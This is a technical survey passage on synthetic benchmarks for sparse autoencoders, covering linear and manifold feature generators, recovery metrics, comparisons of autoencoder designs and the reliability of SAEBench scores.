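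Researchers can also build a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with a known circuit. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from and add to the residual stream, a running vector for each token.

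Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to attention and MLP layers. One example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a variable that is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and one holds the answer. An MLP layer writes the variable, and an attention layer averages it over the tokens so far to get the answer.

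The researcher knows a compiled network's whole computation and the location of each variable. The compiler gives every variable its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, and a numerical variable gets a single dimension. Both encodings use straight directions, so a compiled network cannot provide evidence about which kind of feature networks tend to learn. It also differs from a trained network because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability method.

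Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained one matrix that maps it to fewer dimensions and back, and froze all the other weights. The counting program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. They traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiler had given every position its own dimension, but the compressed network seemed to store the position as a number along a single dimension, replacing a group of mutually exclusive features with one graded feature. Therefore, even a researcher who knows the task and the original program cannot be sure how the network encodes its features once training has changed any weights.

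*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains ordinary transformers to follow known programs. It uses interchange interventions, which run the network on a base input but replace one component's activation with the value it would have on a second input. In the counting program, if the base input is "xacx" but the "is x" variable comes from "aaaa", the program outputs zero everywhere. The method trains the transformer to do the same when the corresponding component's activation is swapped. An older version of the method never intervened on components outside the circuit, so these could still compute part of the output. The stricter version also swaps their activations and penalizes any change in the output.

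The collection contains 86 transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Their weights resemble those of normally trained networks much more than the weights the compiler produces do. The researcher knows which attention head or MLP layer carries each variable, but the training does not determine how that component encodes it, so the encoding could be a direction, several directions or a curve.

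The researchers acknowledge that even the circuits may not be entirely correct, because the outputs changed when they set components outside the circuit to zero. However, they add that many in the field consider this kind of test unreliable. They did not try sparse autoencoders on the collection because each network performs a single small task and has too few features. Researchers who want to compare autoencoders on straight and curved features have therefore used generated activations.

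### How the linear generator works

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend a standard model from dictionary learning research. Their program first gives each of N features a direction in a space of D dimensions. For each feature, it draws D independent numbers from a normal distribution and divides the vector by its length, so that every direction is equally likely. It can then push the directions apart by minimizing the squared dot products between them. The directions stay the same for all samples.

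The mean maximum cosine measures how crowded the feature directions are. It is the average of each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and it is zero if all the directions are perpendicular.

For each new sample, the program first decides which features fire. It draws a normal number gᵢ for every feature, and feature i fires if

gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the feature's intended firing rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a rate of 40% fires when its number exceeds 0.25, and one with a rate of 0.05% fires when its number exceeds 3.29. If the numbers for two features are positively correlated, the features fire together more often than by chance, but each feature's own rate stays the same.

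A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The generator instead builds the correlations from a few shared factors:

gᵢ = Fᵢ₁e₁ + … + Fᵢᵣeᵣ + √δᵢ · ηᵢ

For each sample, the program draws r factors e, which all features share. The term ηᵢ is noise specific to feature i, and the program sets δᵢ so that gᵢ has a variance of one. Two features are correlated if they have similar weights F on the shared factors.

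Each firing feature then gets a strength cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where εᵢ is another normally distributed random number. The strength follows a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with its negative values replaced by zero.

The next rules apply to the many features that belong to trees, in which "dog" might be a child of "animal". If the parent is inactive, the program sets the child's strength to zero. If siblings are mutually exclusive and more than one is active, the program keeps one at random and switches off the rest. It can also multiply a child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average strength, so that "dog" is stronger when "animal" is stronger.

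These rules make children fire less often than intended, so the program raises their sampling rates in advance. It divides a child's rate by the parent's rate and multiplies the result by one plus the number of siblings expected to compete with it.

Finally, the program multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results together with a constant offset, so the linear hypothesis holds exactly in these data.

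### One sample by hand

For example, four features in three dimensions could have these directions, chosen for easy arithmetic: "animal" (1, 0, 0), "dog" (0, 1, 0), "bird" (0, 0, 1) and "outdoors" (0.6, 0, 0.8). "Dog" and "bird" are mutually exclusive children of "animal". The intended rates are 40% for "animal", 20% for "dog", 10% for "bird" and 20% for "outdoors". Each feature's strength has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the offset is zero.

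"Dog" can fire only when "animal" does, so its sampling rate becomes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying by 1 + 0.1/0.4 compensates for the cases where both "dog" and "bird" are drawn but only "bird" is kept, and gives 0.625. The same steps give 0.375 for "bird". With independent draws, the final rates are 20.3% for "dog" and 10.3% for "bird", close to the intended 20% and 10%.

| Feature | Threshold | Number drawn | Strength drawn | Final strength |
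|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.25 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| dog | −0.32 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| bird | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 0 |
| outdoors | 0.84 | 1.10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All four numbers exceed their thresholds. "Animal" is active, so both children may fire, but they exclude each other and the random choice keeps "dog". "Animal" is 1.1 times as strong as its average, which raises "dog" from 4.0 to 4.4. The activation is

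5.5 · (1, 0, 0) + 4.4 · (0, 1, 0) + 5.0 · (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (8.5, 4.4, 4.0).

The autoencoder receives only these last three numbers, while the researcher also has the four final strengths. Projecting the activation onto the "bird" direction gives 4.0 although no bird is present, because "outdoors" overlaps with "bird". The largest cosines of the four features are 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.55.

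### The standard settings

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a mean maximum cosine of about 0.15. Its L0 is 34, so about one feature in 500 is active on a given sample. The firing rates follow a power law and range from 40% down to 0.05% before the other rules apply. The mean strengths fall from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest.

There are 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. Each parent has four mutually exclusive children, so the trees contain 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. The remaining 5,504 features are outside any tree. Random correlations come from 25 shared factors with weights of around 0.1. The typical correlation between two of the underlying normally distributed variables is therefore only about 0.05, positive or negative, so most of the strong dependence between features comes from the trees.

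One of these settings, the length of the activations, comes directly from a language model. Its mean of 28 and standard deviation of 5 match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The power law has a looser justification, since word frequencies and many other natural frequencies follow one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the amount of overlap with a calculation. For N random directions in D dimensions, the mean maximum cosine is close to √(2 ln N / D), which depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. (They print this approximation without the factor of 2, which would give 0.11 here, but their figure of 0.15 agrees with the exact distribution.) On their estimate, 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. The overlap is therefore plausible for a language model if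 it has about a billion features, but nobody knows how many it has.

They recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect that a language model, too, has more features than its autoencoder has latents. Training uses 200 million samples and takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers can change any of the generator's settings, for example by removing the trees or making all features equally frequent, so it can produce a family of linear models.

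### How the manifold generator works

Bhalla and colleagues built their generator to test a theory of how autoencoders represent curves, and did not try to match it to a language model. It implements their additive mixture of manifolds with eight types of shape in six versions each, for a total of 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space.

| Shape | Coordinates needed to specify a point | Dimensions of the flat space it fits in | What differs between the six versions |
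|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | length |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | radius |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 | radius |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | radius |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | distance between turns |
| Möbius strip (a band with a half twist) | 2 | 3 | width |
| Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) | 2 | 3 | length of the spiral, height |
| Torus (a ring-shaped surface) | 2 | 4 | two radii |

Before producing any samples, the program standardizes each shape. It draws 50,000 points from the shape, subtracts their mean, and divides all coordinates by the points' root-mean-square distance from that mean. This centres the shape on the origin and gives its points an average squared distance of one from the origin. The program also gives each shape a random orientation in the 128-dimensional space. It draws a random matrix and extracts from it k perpendicular unit vectors, where k is the number of dimensions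 the shape needs. These vectors serve as the shape's axes, so the shape keeps its size and proportions.

To make one sample, the program picks a few of the 48 shapes, each equally likely to be chosen. It chooses a random point on each, converts the points to the 128-dimensional space, adds them up, and then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 in each coordinate. Bhalla and colleagues keep the noise this small so that reconstruction quality depends on how the autoencoder organizes the shapes rather than how well it removes noise.

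A small version in three dimensions has one circle and one line segment. The circle has a radius of 2 and its axes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The program draws an angle of 30°, which gives the point (1.73, 1) in the plane of the circle. Dividing by the radius gives (0.87, 0.5), and in the full space this becomes

0.87 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.87, 0.3, 0.4).

The segment runs from 0 to 3 and has the axis (0, 0, 1). Its mean is 1.5 and its root-mean-square distance from the mean is 0.87. If the program draws the position 2.25, the standardized value is (2.25 − 1.5)/0.87 = 0.87, and the segment contributes (0, 0, 0.87). The activation is (0.87, 0.30, 1.27), apart from the noise. The ground truth consists of the two active shapes, the angle of 30°, and the position 2.25.

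### Why the shapes need rescaling

An autoencoder's training loss grows with the size of its errors, so without rescaling, the autoencoder would mainly learn the largest shapes. For example, two of the original circles have radii of 3 and 0.5, so their squared lengths are 9 and 0.25. Losing 3% of the larger circle's squared length adds 0.27 to the loss, while leaving out the smaller circle entirely adds only 0.25. The Swiss rolls are larger still, with coordinates that reach about 14. The autoencoder would use most of its latents on them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that spirals are easier for it to represent than circles. Dividing all of a shape's coordinates by the same number avoids this without changing any angles or proportions.

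Rescaling also reduces the variety of shapes. The six circles differ only in radius, so after rescaling they are identical apart from their position in the larger space. The same is true of the spheres, the disks and the segments, so the 48 shapes include at most 28 different ones.

Because it is centred, a standardized segment runs from about −1.73 to 1.73 along its axis, while a feature in the linear generator has only positive strengths. An autoencoder whose latents cannot be negative needs two latents for the segment, one for each half. A point near the middle of a segment or disk is also close to zero, which makes it hard to distinguish from a sample in which that shape is absent. Features in the linear generator seldom cause this problem, because their strengths are usually close to 4 or 5 when active.

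### Differences other than geometry

The two generators come from separate projects and differ in much more than the shape of their features. (The figure of four active shapes is from the samples that Bhalla and colleagues use for evaluation.)

| Setting | Linear generator | Manifold generator |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 48 |
| Dimensions of the activation | 768 | 128 |
| Dimensions the features need in total | 16,384 | 126 |
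| Active at once | 34 on average | exactly 4 |
| Frequency | power law | all equal, 1 in 12 samples |
| Dependence between features | correlations, trees, mutual exclusion | none, except that the number of active shapes is fixed |
| Constant offset | length 0.5 | zero |
| Added noise | none | very small |
| Latents in the autoencoder | 4,096 | 512 |
| Training samples | 200 million | 2 million, used ten times each |

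The generators differ most in how crowded their features are. The linear features need about 21 times as many dimensions as the activation has. The 48 shapes need 126 dimensions and their activation has 128, so they could all be perpendicular to each other, which puts the generator just below the threshold for superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it. The shapes still interfere because they are positioned at random. With only 128 dimensions, a typical axis has a cosine of roughly 0.25 with the closest axis of another shape, compared with 0.15 in the linear generator.

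The autoencoders also have very different capacities relative to what they must represent. With 512 latents for 126 dimensions, each shape can have several more latents than it needs, so tiling is possible. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, there are too few for each feature to have its own, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the squared-error loss then encourages latents to mix several features.

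Unlike the manifold generator, the linear generator also has rare features, which seldom appear in an autoencoder's training data, and correlated features, which an autoencoder can merge into one latent with little increase in loss. Replacing all 48 of the manifold generator's shapes with straight segments would reduce the number of dimensions the features need from 126 to 48 but leave the other differences in place. The autoencoders would therefore still train differently on the two generators, even though neither would contain any curves.

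## How do sparse autoencoders behave when every feature is a direction?

Data from a linear generator are the easiest case for sparse autoencoders, because they have exactly the form that the autoencoders' decoders produce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use their benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Every design they tried fell short, in ways that resemble known problems with autoencoders on language models.

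### Measures of recovery

Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the average. Researchers can compute it for a language model too. The remaining measures need the ground truth.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the learned directions with the true ones. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the sum of the absolute cosines, then averages them. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.8 with "animal" and 0.6 with "dog", and another has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing the first latent with "animal" and the second with "dog" gives an average of 0.45. The opposite pairing gives 0.65, so the MCC is 0.65. In the standard benchmark, a random direction has a cosine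 of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features, so an untrained dictionary would have an MCC close to 0.15 rather than zero.

A latent with a good direction is of little use if it fires on the wrong samples, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires. If a feature is present in 100 samples and its latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.90. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. Accuracy would be uninformative because a detector that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a feature present in 0.1% of samples.

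The reported F1 is an average over latents, so several latents could match the same feature and all score well. The benchmark therefore also includes a uniqueness score, which is the number of different features that the latents match divided by the number of latents.

### Five designs on one benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each. They set the L0 of the autoencoders at values from 15 to 45 and trained five copies from different random seeds at each value. The five designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small:

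- Standard L1 autoencoders have a penalty on the sum of the latents' values.
- JumpReLU autoencoders have a learned threshold for each latent, and a value below the threshold becomes zero.
- BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the largest values in a batch of samples, so the average L0 is fixed but single samples can have more or fewer active latents.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, here a variant of BatchTopK, must reconstruct the activation from the first 128 latents alone, from the first 512, from the first 2,048, and from all 4,096. This pushes common, general features into the early latents.
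- Matching Pursuit autoencoders have no separate encoder. They choose the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, choose the latent that best fits what is left, and so on.

Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but low F1 and MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly the same F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, because when more latents are active, fewer features go undetected but more latents fire when their feature is absent.

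For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on the same activations. Each probe is a linear detector trained on labelled examples of one feature. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The features could therefore be detected linearly from the activations, but the autoencoders failed to extract all of the information needed to do so. The comparison favours the probes in some respects, because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, and they covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.

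### Reconstruction from overlap

The sample worked out by hand for the linear generator shows how Matching Pursuit can reconstruct well and still find the wrong features. The activation was (8.5, 4.4, 4.0), and the active features were "animal", "dog" and "outdoors". With a perfect dictionary, which contains the true directions of all four features, the projections are 8.5 for "animal", 8.3 for "outdoors", 4.4 for "dog" and 4.0 for "bird". Matching Pursuit picks "animal" first and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 4.4, 4.0). It then picks "dog", which leaves (0, 0, 4.0). The projection onto "bird" is now 4.0 and the one onto "outdoors" only 3.2, so it picks "bird", which leaves nothing. The reconstruction is exact, but it includes the inactive feature "bird" instead of "outdoors".

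An encoder that keeps the three largest of the original projections selects the right features, but its reconstruction, (13.5, 4.4, 6.6), is far off because it counts the overlap between "animal" and "outdoors" twice. A trained encoder can correct some of this error.

Three dimensions exaggerate the effect, since any three independent directions can reconstruct every point. But even in higher dimensions, when there are thousands of latents, some latent always overlaps by chance with the part of an activation that hasn't been reconstructed yet. The closest of 4,096 random directions to a random vector accounts for about 0.9% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Matching Pursuit selects the closest latent to the remainder, and repeats this for each latent it is allowed to use. Crowding should therefore help it reconstruct activations without helping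 it find features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. As fewer dimensions made the space more crowded, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for the other designs. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell even as its explained variance rose. They suggest this is why the simple encoders of ordinary autoencoders are so hard to improve on, even though more flexible encoders should do better in theory.

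They also changed other settings of the generator:

| Change to the generator | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger random correlations | Explained variance rises for most designs, F1 falls slightly |
| More or fewer shared factors behind the correlations | Almost no effect |
| Features fire more or less often | Same broad ranking of designs |
| Strengths vary more when a feature fires | MCC rises, but F1 falls for every design |
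| Deeper trees, with two children per parent and up to six levels | Same broad ranking of designs |

The correlation result fits the tendency of autoencoders to merge correlated features. When strengths vary widely, some firings are too weak to distinguish from interference. The activations have length about 28 in 768 dimensions, so projecting one onto the direction of an absent feature typically gives about 28/√768 ≈ 1. A firing of strength 5 stands out from this interference, but one of strength 0.5 doesn't.

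### Later improvements

The gap between the autoencoders and the probes later narrowed. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators had Claude, Anthropic's language model, run its own experiments to raise the scores, with occasional suggestions. The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

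One of the changes came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. The autoencoder encodes the activation and subtracts its reconstruction from the activation. It then encodes the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to the original latent values, and selects the active latents again. One such correction worked best. With more than three, explained variance went up but the latents followed the true features less well, much as with Matching Pursuit. Other changes included starting with a higher L0 and lowering it during training, and sorting the latents by how often they fire before dividing them into Matryoshka levels.

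Latents can detect features almost perfectly while their directions have an average cosine of only 0.84 with the true ones, partly because there are four times as many features as latents. Suppose "animal" has a latent but its four children do not, and each child is present in a fifth of the animal samples with the same strength as "animal". Squared error is then lowest when the latent's direction is that of "animal" plus a fifth of each child's direction. If the five true directions are perpendicular, the latent's cosine with "animal" is 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.04) ≈ 0.93, even if it fires on exactly the right samples. In the post's test of this limit, a decoder with 4,096 latents trained on the true feature strengths had an MCC of only about 0.87.

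In a comment on the post, another researcher, Bussmann, reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, also found by Claude agents. The method checks whether removing each active latent would harm the reconstruction, and switches off the roughly one third that contribute little. It scores higher than the linear probes, which is possible because each probe detects its feature without accounting for which other features are active.

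The author planned to test Claude's changes on a range of models with different properties, suspecting that Claude had tuned them too closely to this one synthetic model. A commenter was also concerned that the experiments optimized the evaluation score directly, so some of the gains could be noise. Results on language models were mixed. The extra encoding step seemed to break the autoencoders at the 0.3 setting, and any benefit from a smaller correction was hard to separate from noise. If methods that fix the errors on linear data keep failing on language models, the cause could be curved features or the generator's other settings.

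### Failures that don't require curves

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear both on their benchmark and in earlier work on language models: Matryoshka autoencoders learn good features but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but learn poor features, supervised probes outperform autoencoders, precision trades off against recall, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform similarly. All the benchmark's features are directions by construction, so autoencoders can fail in these ways even when every feature is a direction. This weakens a common explanation for such failures on language models, which is that the features may not be directions.

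Whether the failures favour either hypothesis depends on the ratio

P(failures | straight features) / P(failures | some curved features).

The benchmark shows that these failures can be likely when every feature is a direction. Measuring how likely they are when features are manifolds requires a generator with manifolds. If that generator produces the same failures just as readily, the likelihood ratio is about one, and seeing them in a language model doesn't favor either hypothesis. They would support the linear hypothesis only if curved features made them less likely.

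Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is in how autoencoders are designed and trained rather than in the representation hypothesis. This conclusion is true of their generated data, and the later rise in F1 supports it. It is too strong for language models, where an autoencoder might both merge correlated straight features and break up curved ones.

### A simpler but more crowded generator

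*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found much worse failures on data without trees or correlations. The generator had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Features fired independently, with 20 active on average and strengths close to 1. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so unlike in the previous benchmark, there were enough latents for each feature to have its own.

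In one setting where all features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better recovery to its stricter limit, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

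In the other setting, firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. Explained variance was about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Such a reconstruction is possible without the true features because the activations have only 100 dimensions. Of 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given activation accounts for about 12% of its squared length, and an autoencoder can combine 20 directions. Features are also harder to detect than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark. Projecting an activation onto an absent feature's direction typically gives about 0.5, while a present feature has a strength of about 1. In the larger benchmark, these figures are about 1 and 4 to 5. With over 3,000 absent features in the smaller setup, dozens will give projections as large as a present feature's strength.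 Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of the dictionaries people train on language models, but interference depends much more on the number of dimensions than on that ratio, so their data may have far more interference than a language model's activations.

They also ran their four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first on this generator, but they had not tested plain TopK, and the two teams used different measures and training procedures. The ranking of designs is unsettled even when the true features are known.

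### Random directions on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual scores on language models show that an autoencoder has found real features. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B. One version has a frozen decoder, with directions fixed at their random starting values. Another has a frozen encoder, so random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training can adjust only its threshold and decoder direction. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

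For BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the scores were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately the single most informative latent identifies a property such as a text's language or topic, with 0.50 expected from guessing. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" changes the country the model names without changing, say, the language. A further test used one language model to describe what each latent responds to and another to predict from that description when the latent fires. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained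 version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any property by chance, and the editing test also searches for the best set of latents to replace. So high scores don't show that the latents correspond to the model's own features. This matters for the linear hypothesis because people have often taken interpretable, useful latents as a sign that language models store features as directions.

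The "random" directions in these autoencoders can still contain information about the model. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 0.6 is a substantial alignment, and the soft-frozen autoencoder can learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with such a direction. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores remained at 0.64 and 0.68. For the frozen decoder in the table, they drew the random directions to match the covariance of real activations, so even these contain some information about the model.

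The trained autoencoders beat the handicapped versions in most comparisons, even though the averages were close. Across designs and models, they had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20. TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

### Can the benchmarks recognize a good autoencoder?

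If the usual scores are weak evidence of good features, they may also be a poor way to compare a language model with a generated one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the main scores in SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for autoencoders on language models. Chanin adapted three kinds of test to run on the linear generator, where he could compare the results with MCC and F1.

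The panel had 35 autoencoders, from five designs at seven values of L0. Chanin added degraded controls, such as an autoencoder with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. He also added an oracle, which any sensible test should rank first because its decoder contains the true directions of the first 4,096 features and its encoder returns their exact strengths.

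Spurious correlation removal did not reliably give better autoencoders higher scores. In this test, the researcher trains a probe for one feature on data where a second feature always accompanies it, so the probe learns to rely on both. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with the second feature and measures how much of the bias disappears. With the standard choice of 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the oracle, and the rank correlation between score and MCC was 0.65. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

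Targeted probe perturbation is set up similarly. It switches off the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes still work. At the standard setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. When Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and switched off 500 latents, scores on both tests fell during training, so an untrained autoencoder would wrongly look better than a trained one.

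Sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few latents, correlated much more strongly with MCC, at 0.49 to 0.76 for single features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn. But with 16 latents, probing accuracy was already above 0.99 for nearly every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Shuffling the decoder of a real Gemma autoencoder gave every latent the wrong direction, but it changed the scores on two versions of sparse probing and on the test based on written descriptions by at most 0.001. The causal editing score, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The probing and description tests depend only on when latents fire, so a good score on them is no evidence about whether features are directions.

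These results also weaken one of the parallels between the linear generator and language models. Matryoshka's reputation for good features on language models comes from SAEBench, which includes the two tests that Chanin advises against. The gap between autoencoders and supervised probes doesn't depend on those tests, so it is a more reliable comparison.

Reconstruction error distinguished Chanin's autoencoders more clearly and consistently than any other score on Gemma. It could be measured precisely when comparing generated activations with real ones. But Matching Pursuit lowers this error without finding the true features, and an autoencoder with enough latents can also lower it on a circle.

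## How do sparse autoencoders behave when some features are manifolds?

A latent can only add more or less of one direction, so an autoencoder has to combine several latents to reconstruct a curved feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on generated activations with known curved shapes to see which combinations the autoencoders learn. They conclude that autoencoders tend to spread a shape over more latents than it needs, and that this explains several known problems with autoencoders on language models. They did not test whether correlated straight features cause the same problems, which they would have to rule out to support that explanation.

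### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose a shape M fits into a flat subspace of q dimensions. By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, an autoencoder captures M with precision ε if a fixed set S of at most q latents is enough to reconstruct it:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M, where the sum runs over the latents i in S.

Here zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and Dᵢ is its direction. The same few latents have to work for the whole shape.

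If the autoencoder has more than q latents available, it can tile the shape instead. With the 32 evenly spaced directions in the plane of a circle, using only the nearest direction at each point is shattering, while using the nearest five is dilution, since the group of active latents changes gradually along the circle. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretability, because neither a single latent nor a small group corresponds to the whole feature.

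They also define the three cases by the signs of the Ising couplings within a group of latents:

ρ = (positive couplings − negative couplings) / number of pairs.

A small group with ρ near 1 indicates capture, a large group with ρ near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with ρ near 0 indicates dilution.

These definitions don't fit latents that cannot be negative. A circle has two dimensions, but it takes at least three such latents to reach every point on it. The four latents for u, −u, v and −v reconstruct a circle exactly, but they exceed the limit of two. Their ρ is also only (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, because u and −u never fire together, and neither do v and −v.

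### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a low reconstruction error implies capture under certain conditions. The theorem concerns a shape M in a subspace of q dimensions and assumes that:

1. q of the latents have directions that span exactly this subspace.
2. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, is below 1/(2q − 1).
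3. The reconstruction error is at most ε at every point of M.

An idealized encoder with this dictionary then captures M with a precision of Cε, where C depends only on μ and q.

The proof compares two sets of coefficients for the same point. The q latents in the chosen group span the subspace, so they can reconstruct the point exactly with some coefficients c. The encoder's coefficients z reconstruct it to within ε, so z − c decodes to a vector no longer than ε. If z has at most q non-zero entries, z − c involves at most 2q latents. Any 2q directions with a coherence below 1/(2q − 1) are linearly independent, so large coefficients cannot cancel, and every entry of z − c must be small. Since c is zero outside the group, z must be small there too, and removing the latents outside the group adds only a small error.

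The second condition is strict, requiring coherence below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. Even 512 random directions in 128 dimensions violate it, since the closest pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.38. A dictionary that tiles a circle also violates it, because neighbouring tiles have similar directions. The theorem therefore excludes tiling by assumption and doesn't show that training leads to a dictionary without tiles.

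The idealized encoder is a form of matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, while a trained autoencoder chooses all its latents in one step. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap between the theorem and practice. The theorem is also limited to points on a single shape, whereas an activation is a sum of points on several shapes.

### Autoencoders trained on planted shapes

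The experiment used the manifold generator, with 48 shapes in 128 dimensions and four shapes active in each evaluation sample. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied k, the number of latents that can be active at once, from 3 to 25.

They scored capture separately for each shape. They chose the latent whose direction explained the most variance in the shape's true contribution, removed the part of the contribution along that direction, and repeated the process on the remainder. They then decoded using only the chosen latents and calculated R², the share of the variance in the shape's contribution that this reconstructed. An R² near 1 with as many latents as the shape has dimensions indicates capture.

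The score peaked near k = 4 and fell on both sides. To describe the other regimes, they also counted the latents that fired on at least a tenth of a shape's points and measured how widely each latent's points were spread over the shape. At the lowest k, the autoencoder split each shape among unrelated groups of latents, many of which it also used for other shapes. At high k, the result was dilution, with many redundant latents firing at each point. They tried only one value below the peak, k = 3, so there is little evidence for a separate regime there.

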